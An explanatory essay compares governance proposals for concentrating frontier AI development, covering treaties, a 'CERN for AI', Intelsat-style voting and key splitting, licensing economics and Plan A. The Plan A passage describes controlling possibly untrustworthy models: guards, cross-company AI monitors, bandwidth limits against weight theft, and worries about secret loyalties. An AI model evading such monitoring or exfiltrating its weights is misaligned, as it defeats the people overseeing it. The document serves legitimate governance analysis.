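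The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* divides AI into four tiers, similar to the 1946 division between safe and dangerous work but with a prohibition added for the highest risk. Low-risk AI needs no international rules, and higher-risk AI needs a licence based on common standards. Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run very high-risk AI, and nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist.

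### Which projects called a "CERN for AI" are monopolies

Many proposals for joint AI projects take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. European states founded it in 1954 because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Science|Business attributes its success partly to a founding treaty, freedom from industrial control and stable public money. CERN has never had a legal monopoly on particle physics, and Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a rival collider until 2011. A "CERN for AI" without such a monopoly would therefore leave everyone else free to train any model they liked.

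The safety project that Ho and colleagues describe would have its own computing power but get its models through agreements with leading developers, so it would depend on those developers continuing their work. Chatham House also sees a CERN for AI as a possible broker of access to companies' systems, which would let researchers compare the safety of different companies' models.

The European versions are meant to compete with foreign developers. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes spending €35 billion over three years so that Europe could build its own frontier models. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* presents the project as perhaps the EU's last chance to catch up.

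Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, extend the idea to "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have substantial talent and computing capacity but cannot individually afford a frontier programme. They estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. They project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. They argue for pooling resources because training costs the same however many countries use the result. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If the partnership succeeded, it would add a competitor to the top tier of developers.

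*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and Western companies. It calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". Its preferred model for the partnership is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The partners could use their control of the chip supply to discourage unsafe work elsewhere, which might hold rivals back without making their work illegal.

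Brundage's version is harder to classify. It would combine many companies and countries in one civilian project, perhaps spread over several sites. Members would first secure their chips and data centres against theft by the most capable states, then agree on how to keep stronger models safe, and only then pool their resources to build superhuman AI and distribute weaker versions of it. Building a competing system "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the project had progressed. States that never joined would be free to continue, and members would watch them through surveillance and espionage, as they do now. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a stricter proposal by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, which would centralise frontier training in one project and let only states that accepted verifiable rules import large numbers of chips.

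Readers can classify a proposal by checking whether it has a rule that binds people outside the project and someone with the power to enforce it. Without such a rule, words such as "joint" and "centralised" describe only how the members organise themselves. The source of the project's models is another clue, since a laboratory that borrows models from companies needs those companies to keep making them. A budget based on the need to catch up also implies that the project will have competitors. Membership matters too, because a treaty among bridge powers could not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou even if it prohibited one.

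| Project | May outsiders do the same work? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, the physics laboratory | Yes | It shares the cost of large machines |
| Ho and colleagues | Yes | It gets models from outside developers |
| CFG | Yes | Its purpose is to catch up |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Yes | Its purpose is to compete |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Yes, if they can get the chips | Partners control the chip supply |
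| Brundage | At first, and perhaps not later | The law may change as the project grows |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | No | Very high-risk AI is lawful only in the joint laboratory |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No | A global moratorium covers everyone else |

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the projects politicians might fund would do little for safety, because a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused. Pausing and then merging the leading companies would help, but the essay considers this unrealistic because company leaders have too much ego and even Mistral, a French developer well behind the frontier, would resist being absorbed. It proposes starting with a treaty on prohibited kinds of AI and adding an inspection agency later.

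Some people who would have to agree to a merger are less opposed than this suggests. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at Davos that January. Asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed, he replied "I think so", and said he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI came close. His answer depends on everyone else agreeing, and the Baruch Plan failed because it could not get that kind of agreement.

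Brundage's remedy is to start with small commitments. One company commits 1 percent of its computing power, another matches it, the first raises its share to 3 percent, and so on. Some commitments would take effect only once enough other companies had signed. The companies would probably need an exemption from competition law. Gradual commitments might bring them into a joint safety project, but it is harder to divide the last step, in which a company gives up its best model and its right to build another.

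### What a monopoly does to the race

The main argument for one licensee is that it has nobody to race. Companies with similar models lose customers if they delay a release for more testing, while a project far ahead of everyone else can take its time. Brundage adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one company, and perhaps not the one with the most dangerous model.

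But a consortium with no rivals inside the tier may still have rivals outside it. In the early stages of Brundage's plan, outsiders can legally continue, and he acknowledges that the more numerous and competent they are, the less time the project can slow down for. Under MAGIC, how long it can slow down depends on how well members enforce the line. A state might also join, learn the consortium's methods and use them in a secret project at home. Brundage would therefore keep different technical secrets in different parts of the project, so that no single defector could take them all.

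A monopoly could also make inspection easier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that ensuring safety and security may be relatively efficient when an international institution does much of the frontier work. Judging whether a training run is safe takes rare expertise, and inspectors would need it at only one site. Elsewhere they would only have to confirm that no frontier training run was taking place.

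Inspectors would have to confirm compliance everywhere, which is harder for AI than it would have been for uranium under the 1946 plan. MAGIC's chip directory would show them where the chips are, but not how they are being used. To make a violation as easy to recognize as an illegal uranium mine, the consortium would have to own all the advanced chips or the factories that make them. That is close to the total monopoly that the 1946 advisers thought states would refuse.

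### Objections to having only one developer

Critics call a consortium a single point of failure, a term from engineering. In a machine, a spare part protects against a breakdown, but a second laboratory doesn't protect against an accident that harms everyone, because either laboratory could cause it. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 1 percent chance a year of causing such an accident. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. A consortium would then be safer unless its own chance were almost five times that of a single developer. If the five use similar methods and would make the same mistakes, their combined risk is lower and the consortium's advantage shrinks.

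The objection is stronger when it concerns theft and bad judgement. The consortium would hold the most capable weights in the world, and every intelligence service would know where they were. Hausenloy and colleagues take comfort from the Manhattan Project, whose purpose the American military kept from the public despite a peak workforce of 130,000. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A consortium that recruited from rival states would find it harder to exclude spies. Restricting each person's access more tightly would limit what a spy could take, but also what colleagues could check. Brundage also worries that too much separation might prevent the outside world from trusting the project.

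A monopoly may also settle on the wrong research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Slower progress would be a serious problem for MAGIC, which cannot expand without a proof of safety that nobody yet knows how to provide. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. One body would still hold the exclusive right to top-tier work, so the laboratories would have less reason to race than separate companies. They could also check each other's evidence for errors. However, up to nine sites would need guarding, and more people would know the secrets.

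Brundage concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. ITER, the international fusion reactor in France that several of these proposals take as a model, is about a decade behind schedule. Delay does less harm if the consortium is meant to proceed slowly, provided that its members keep outsiders below the line. It would do more harm if the consortium had to shut down a dangerous training run or lower the line after a discovery, and its members could not agree. Brundage would leave tasks such as chip design to companies that do them better, and wants the founders to discuss in advance how they would wind the project up. If a consortium with a legal monopoly closes, its members must decide whether to let someone else into the top tier or let no one in, whereas an ordinary joint venture can close and leave the field to others.

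## Deciding who controls the consortium

A treaty can give one project the sole right to build the most capable AI and still leave a single government in charge of that project. To prevent this, the founding states have to agree on how to count votes, who holds the model weights, who can switch off the chips and who gets the profits. The most concrete proposal is "Intelsat for AGI", which William MacAskill sets out, with a draft treaty in plain English, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and includes them so that others can criticise them. The note's definition of AGI is stricter than some because it also requires the AI to be cheaper than people at any level of expertise.

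### How Intelsat began

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned its own satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that officials expected AT&T to serve only rich countries and wanted a system that would win over poorer ones in the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global network with other nations. The United States negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It avoided the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

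The members signed an interim agreement in 1964 that gave each of them votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. Most decisions needed only a simple majority. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days, the margin on some of these matters fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not stop them.

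Newcomers together could hold at most 17 percent, which kept the American share just above half. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

### How the United States lost control and Intelsat lost its monopoly

The allies had accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, capped any governor's vote at 40 percent and divided the excess equally among the others (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). Substantive decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting shares. A governor with 40 percent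 could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second.

The new treaty did little to protect the monopoly, because the assembly of member states could only make recommendations if a member planned its own international satellites. President Reagan declared in 1984 that competing systems were in the national interest, and the company PanAmSat began launching satellites four years later (Hecker, 2005, *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*). In telephone service, competition came mainly from fibre-optic cables, according to GAO's *Competition in International Satellite Communications*. Intelsat's members found their own decision-making too slow for this market and turned the organisation into a private company in 2001. Another satellite operator, SES, has since bought it (SES, 2025).

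An AI monopoly could end in the same two ways. Its leading member might decide it would do better by competing, or outsiders might find a method the monopoly did not cover, such as training efficient enough to stay below a FLOP threshold.

### Votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI.

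Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", including non-members that stay below the training threshold and do not attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends this on the grounds that allies can get most of the benefits of a joint project by influencing only a few major decisions. These include choosing the company, limiting what values and loyalties it may give the AI, deploying a model, publishing its weights and amending the treaty.

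In MacAskill's main proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Any four founders can block a decision, as the four chip-supply countries could by voting together. The United States could block one alone, since everyone else has only 48 percent of the votes. The nine founders together have 67 percent, just over two-thirds, so non-founders could not block a decision that all nine supported.

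The allies' influence depends on what counts as a major decision. The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include starting or stopping a training run, or approving a member's run outside the project. The project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, might cover these cases. If it does not, the United States could approve an American company's training run over the objections of all eight allies.

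### If companies buy the shares for sale

Companies might buy the entire 23 percent. Since they cannot vote, the treaty has to specify whether "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all shares or of the shares that carry votes. If it means all shares, the United States still has 52 percent and needs almost 15 points from other countries. If it means voting shares, the United States has

52 / (52 + 15 + 10) = 52/77 ≈ 67.5%

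and clears two-thirds alone. The requirement for six founders would then be the only remaining check.

If c percent of the shares carry no vote, the American share of the votes is 52/(100 − c), which reaches two-thirds when c is 22. Companies would therefore have to buy almost all the shares on offer to bring the United States to two-thirds. But the project would sell the shares in stages, and nobody can vote with unsold shares. If only voting shares counted, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes on the first day, before the project had chosen a company or decided what values its AI should have.

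| Who can vote, and how the threshold works | US share | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the 23 percent and vote with it | 52% | No |
| Companies buy it, and the threshold counts all shares | 52% | No |
| Companies buy it, and the threshold counts only voting shares | 67.5% | Yes |
| The same, but non-members in good standing cannot vote | 77.6% | Yes |

The draft treaty does not settle the question. It makes votes proportional to ownership and gives companies no votes, but it has no rule for recalculating the remaining shares. It also omits the founders' count and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If the shares were recalculated, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. The last row of the table is possible because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members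 may have no vote.

The founders' count may simply have been left out of an informal draft, but the treaty would bind governments, not the proposal behind it. Intelsat's treaties were drafted more carefully. The 1964 agreement set its special majorities above the largest member's vote, so the United States needed partners to reach them however the shares changed. The 1971 agreement specified who received the votes above the cap.

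### Split weights

Voting rules would not stop the United States from seizing the data centres on its territory once AGI worked. MacAskill would therefore put half the computing capacity in other founding countries, give every founding member's leaders access to off switches, and encrypt the model weights so that six founding members have to cooperate to unlock them.

One way to do this is Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of dividing a secret number among several people. Here the secret s would be the key that decrypts the weights. The project would choose five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and use them to define a curve:

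f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would receive one point on the curve, other than the point at x = 0. Six points determine the whole curve, including its value at x = 0, which is s. With only five points, every possible value of s fits equally well, so five founders learn nothing about the key. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

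Encryption protects the weights in storage, but chips need them decrypted to run or train the model. AGI would probably run all the time, so whoever controlled the building might have many chances to copy the decrypted weights. Once they had a copy, the allies' parts of the key would no longer protect the model. Special hardware could decrypt the weights only inside the chip, but the allies would then have to trust whoever designed it. MacAskill includes this part of the plan only if it is technically feasible.

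Splitting the key also gives the founders new powers. After a shutdown, four founders could withhold their parts and prevent the project from restarting its model. Six allies could also unlock the weights without the United States, because the rule depends on the number of founders, not their shares.

### Off switches

Four founders would have to act together to block a major decision, but any single founder could turn off the data centres. A government might threaten to do this to win an unrelated dispute, or a hacker might break into one of the nine control systems. More off switches make seizure harder but accidental or malicious shutdowns more likely.

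The switches could also fail when the allies need them. Soldiers from the host country could disconnect the equipment before anyone abroad noticed, and switching off one site would not affect weights already copied to another.

MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches anyway. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the proposal, he offers an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and may destroy its own if others break the agreement. American officials would find this easier to accept because the allies could not destroy American chips, but that also makes it a weaker check. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them all, the United States could continue at about half the speed.

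### Dividing the profits

Members would share the profits in proportion to their investment and could buy advanced chips. Non-members in good standing would get their shares free, along with access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10 percent reserved for these non-members would be divided equally among them and half by population. If nearly every country outside the founding group qualified, India would receive about 1 percent of the profits and a very small country about 0.03 percent.

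Even a small share could be worth a great deal if AGI did most of the world's work, but a country that lost its good standing would lose its share and all AI-related trade. It would have no practical way to enforce the promise about sovereignty against states with far more capable AI. Under one reading of the draft treaty, the United States alone could decide which countries are in good standing.

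### The fear of concentrated power

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other states and stop anyone from building a rival system. The project's board, which would have the final say over how the AI behaves, would then decide what happened to everyone. They do not treat this as certain, because it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether one project captures it.

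Their main remedy is to share control among several democracies. In a deliberately simple model, each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting autocratic power. If n leaders have to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 percent for four leaders.

In "Intelsat for AGI", the number of founders a would-be autocrat needs, n, depends on the aim. A major decision requires six founders, so the chance is about 0.006 percent. An ordinary decision or the seizure of an American data centre requires only the United States, so the chance is again 20 percent. On this model, the allies' votes provide very little protection unless the physical checks also work.

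The calculation also assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to MacAskill and Hadshar online, points out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home. The same authoritarian movement could win elections in several member countries. If the chance of this happening in six of them were 5 percent, the overall risk would be at least that high, far above the model's figure.

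Another commenter doubts that any elected government is safe with so much power, because no democracy has had the chance to seize control so quickly. The commenter would instead train AI across many small computers with many owners. That would disperse control, but it would give up the exclusive licence and most of the ability to inspect training.

MacAskill would prohibit the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, and would replace the arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, although the permanent treaty took effect about three years later than planned. But in 1964 all sides expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledged in its history of Intelsat that the United States would have less reason to give up control if AGI increased its lead.

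*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and detailed plans for responding to stolen weights or an internal power grab. These internal checks could help expose a plot by managers or contractors, but they would do less against a government that already had the legal authority to give the orders.

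MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that using AI to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would make a monopoly less necessary, but the danger of giving one organisation so much power would remain.

### A coalition of democracies, a body with China, or the United Nations

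The case for a coalition of democracies rests mainly on what the United States might accept. MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern. Among the countries most likely to join a joint AGI project, the figure was 31 percent. This is some evidence for choosing members carefully, although public attitudes are a poor guide to how a particular government would act on the board.

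This coalition leaves out China, the country most able to build a rival. MacAskill would invite China to buy shares, and would keep Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make Chinese membership more likely. But even if China bought the full 23 percent and won over every country in good standing, it would have 33 percent of the votes and could not block a major decision. Chinese leaders would have to give up top-tier work at home in exchange for profits and a minority vote in an American-led project.

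China would have more reason to trust a body in which it had a veto, as it would under the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence. A shared veto would let either country block a training run if every run needs approval, or keep one going if stopping it needs a vote. It therefore suits a body that mostly prevents dangerous work better than one that has to make frequent decisions about building AGI. China's veto would also give an authoritarian government a say in the AI's values.

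A UN-led project would represent the most people and have the best claim to legitimacy, but disputes in the Security Council could paralyse it. Giving each country one vote would avoid the great powers' veto, but MacAskill and Hadshar calculate that each person in about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Allocating votes by population would be fairer today, but they worry that after AGI a country could gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens. They prefer fixed, weighted votes, though they acknowledge that the weights could eventually become very unfair.

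Intelsat's 1971 treaty set up a board with weighted votes and an assembly in which each country had one vote. The assembly considered general policy, but its powers there were mostly advisory. An AI consortium could give a similar assembly a binding vote on a few questions, such as whether to begin building superintelligence, and leave the daily work to the founders.

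## Licensing a few companies or laboratories

A government that wants to control the most capable AI can license existing companies instead of founding a consortium, and let them keep competing subject to conditions. The main choice is then how many companies to license, and several proposals leave that to the market.

### From a development licence to staged approval

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues outlined a development licence for developers that protect their models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks of each training run before it begins. They note that an authority could license either the company or the activity. Licensing companies creates a group of insiders who can train what they like between inspections, whereas licensing individual training runs requires even the most established developer to apply again for each one.

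*Certified Safe* (2024) works out a version of the second kind, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. This is called approval regulation, because a company has to prove that its product is safe before it may sell it, and sometimes before it may build it. Any model above a large compute threshold would go through four stages:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects to appear along the way. The regulator checks the safety and security measures and authorises the run.
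2. During training, the regulator monitors the run and lists the requirements for legal release. The developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. After release, the developer must keep to a document that sets out the legal uses of the model and the continuing safety and security duties.

The regulator can check the first-stage forecast during training. If a half-trained model can already do what the developer predicted for the finished model, nobody should trust the rest of the forecast.

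*Certified Safe* acknowledges that no one yet has a complete list of requirements, or reliable experiments for testing them. It also warns that a developer might use an unapproved model internally. If the regulator can't write the list, it can't certify any model. That would amount to a ban on release, but the developer would still have the weights of the model it had already trained.

The idea had powerful supporters at first. *Certified Safe* counts the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public advocates of approval regulation, and Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls showing 52 and 70 percent support. Congress has not adopted either design, although the release controls of 2026 resemble part of one. Lawmakers have been considering other frameworks, including a blueprint from OpenAI and the draft Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*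 (Khan, 2026) dates both to June 2026. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid overregulation for now and build up the government's capacity first. That would at least address Anderljung and colleagues' worry that a regulator without enough experts would come to depend on the companies it was meant to control.

### ControlAI's licences and Bengio's laboratories

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that national AI safety institutes issue training, compute and application licences. An applicant for a training licence would need a plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Data centres would have to track their hardware and know their customers. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would get automatic approval unless they made the model significantly more capable. A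 safety board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

ControlAI puts no limit on the number of licensees, and with a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP there could be dozens. But it would also prohibit developing any AI, even below that threshold, without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. A regulator could enforce this prohibition by deleting the system and prosecuting the developer. The number of companies that could work in the top tier would therefore depend on how robust an argument the board demanded.

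In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told the US Senate that research on defences against dangerous AI should take place in several secure laboratories under multilateral oversight. He wanted them to be non-profit, which would remove the commercial reason to hurry, and he wanted several so that the failure or capture of one would not leave everyone else defenceless. The network would work alongside regulated companies, so it would have a monopoly only if a treaty gave it one. In that case it would look much like the fallback that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for MAGIC.

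### Fixed places or expensive conditions

An authority can keep the number of licensees small by fixing it in advance, or by licensing everyone who qualifies but setting conditions so expensive that few meet them. The Cournot model, a standard economic model of competition between a few firms, makes the difference easier to see.

Suppose n licensees sell the same service. Let a be the most that any customer would pay for a unit, c the cost of supplying one more, and b the rate at which the price falls as supply grows. If each licensee chooses its output in the light of what the others supply, then

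price = c + (a − c)/(n + 1)

earnings of each licensee = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

Out of these earnings, each licensee has to pay a fixed cost F for training, security and compliance. Developers keep entering until one more could not cover F, so n is the largest whole number for which

n + 1 ≤ (a − c)/√(bF)

The table starts from a market with room for nine developers and raises the fixed cost.

| Fixed cost, compared with the start | Licensees | Price above cost, as a share of a − c |
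|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 4 times | 4 | 20% |
| 11 times | 2 | 33% |
| 25 times | 1 | 50% |
| More than 25 times | 0 | No service |

In the last row, the authority would license anyone who met the conditions, but no company could afford to apply, so the result would be a de facto ban. The numbers are only illustrative. Real developers sell different products and may accept years of losses in the hope of later profits, and a state laboratory need not cover its costs. Cheap models below the line would also limit what licensees could charge, at least for tasks those models do nearly as well.

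If the fixed cost stays where it started and the authority allows only two licensees, customers pay the same price as in the third row, but each licensee earns about 11 times the fixed cost and keeps about 10 times that cost after paying it. Under expensive conditions, licensees would instead spend most of that money on meeting the conditions, which is a good use of it if the conditions make the work safer.

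### Newcomers, favouritism and capture

Applicants have good reason to lobby hard for a place worth ten times what it costs to run. If officials choose the winners on merit, they control who receives something very valuable, and the Center for American Progress's fear of a president who favours a company his family has invested in becomes more serious. An auction would bring the profit to the public, but the highest bidder might not be the safest developer. A lottery among qualified applicants is harder to corrupt, but the authority might have to turn away the best of them.

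If the number of licences is fixed, a newcomer with a safer design has to wait for a vacancy or sell itself to a licensee. If any developer that meets the conditions can get a licence, the newcomer can apply at once, but must pay for security and testing before it earns anything. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies so that smaller organisations can comply. A regulator that relies on high costs to keep the group small can't also subsidise entry, and should probably say openly whether it wants a small group or easier entry.

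Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, also works differently under open qualification than under a fixed number of licensees. Existing licensees gain from stricter conditions that they already meet, so under open qualification they have a reason to support expensive rules of little value. If the number of licensees is fixed, they would instead try to keep that number low. Anderljung and colleagues list several protections against capture, including independent experts, rotating staff, and a waiting period before a former official may work for a regulated company. If there are only three licensees, a waiting period bars former officials from most of the employers that need their skills, which will make officials harder to recruit.

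The aviation model has this weakness too. *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing is one of only two large makers of airliners, so withdrawing its permission to build them was never a realistic threat. A government with two AI licensees, each serving half the economy, would have the same difficulty making a credible threat to revoke a license.

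### Open global investment

In 2025, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, proposed a model he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and states all over the world could buy shares in them. The model concerns who owns the developers more than how many there are. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already comes fairly close to it.

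Much of the design is meant to stop the host government from seizing the company. Foreign governments could each own up to perhaps 20 percent of it. The host would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell, and the company would spread its data centres over several countries. Powerful investors around the world would then lose money if the host broke its promise. Bostrom also expects ordinary property law to hold up better than an institution invented for AGI.

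He compares the distribution of ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, and it is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. By this measure a listed company is slightly less unequal, although the poorest countries would have almost no say in either.

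Votes could be much more concentrated than profits. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held one percent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but the share structure doesn't guarantee that.

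Bostrom does not choose between one company and several. In the single-company version, governments could restrict competitors' access to chips and let the favoured company buy those competitors, which would close the top tier of AI development without a formal list of permitted developers. In the version with several companies, the tier stays open to competitors. In both versions, the host government could stop development until the company met safety standards. Rival states might well still build their own AGI, and Bostrom claims only that a stake in the leading company would make them somewhat less eager to do so.

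### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, sets out a scheme with many developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan in July. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and allow "dozens of companies globally to catch up to the frontier". They also accept what the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each could destroy the other's computing capacity. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

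The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how they would enforce it. The governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large sites use. They then move the chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. The plan licenses data centres, so a new company can train a model at a whitesite without having to join a list of approved developers.

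In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models at these sites, up to a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most able humans. The pause can hold even if the models are untrustworthy, because guards search people for storage devices, AIs from other companies and countries watch what the models do, and humans investigate anything suspicious. Meanwhile, researchers use the models to work on alignment. Around 2040, if everyone is very confident in the result of that work, aligned AIs take over the last safeguards against dangers such as a coup or a nuclear launch, and work on superintelligence can begin. *Introducing Plan A* adds that if the AIs say they need until 2100, people should wait.

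Below the ceiling, then, Plan A is a fairly open licensing scheme, and above it there is a ban with a restart test.

Under the plan described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the model designs, training methods and alignment techniques used in frontier training data centres would be public, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that such openness would make it much harder for a company to give an AI secret loyalties. But it acknowledges that governments would have to make the world's most powerful companies give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and it expects a more limited system of outside audits instead.

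Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, since Chinese companies would get both the research and the time to catch up. China, in turn, would be likely to reject a deal that kept the American lead. The plan's weakest point seems to be that inspection can show both sides are keeping to a bargain but gives the leading side no reason to make one.

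Open research could also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The same share of the five leading developers' capacity at the end of 2025 is about 92,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in seven months. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on algorithms improving slowly. Under the plan, regulators would steer companies towards gains that come from more computing power, because any hidden project could use a better algorithm once it was published.

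A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted to restrict research to people with security clearances, so that ideas spread more slowly. Another commenter replied that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would still learn of an efficient algorithm and could use it in secret. One of the scenario's authors added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. The reader's proposal might gain time if dangerous algorithms are still far off, but it would do little once two governments had one.

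### One, a few or many

Competition inside the tier depends on more than the number of companies, since four evenly matched ones may race as hard as forty. A ceiling like Plan A's reduces racing more than a short list of licensees does, because no company gains by reaching a level it isn't allowed to pass. An authority could impose the same ceiling on four licensees, and four might also be easier to stop than forty.

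Theft gets harder to prevent as the number of licensees grows. If each has an independent 5 percent chance a year of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 5 percent for one licensee, 23 percent for five and 79 percent for thirty. A single site would attract more spies, but it could also have the best guards. Plan A publishes the methods, so that a thief has less to gain, and slows the data centre's outgoing connection so much that copying the weights would take decades. A one-terabyte model would take 20 years to copy at about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than most dial-up modems. Researchers could work with such a connection, but a data centre that served the public could not, so models on general sale would need other protection.

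More laboratories can catch more mistakes, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. Three independent reviewers would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But if half of that 20 percent comes from a blind spot that every reviewer shares, all three would miss it about 10 percent of the time, and adding a hundred more reviewers would hardly help. Licensees may well share blind spots, because they hire from one another, use similar designs and have to pass the same official tests. Public research makes their methods even more alike, although it also lets people outside the industry look for the flaw.

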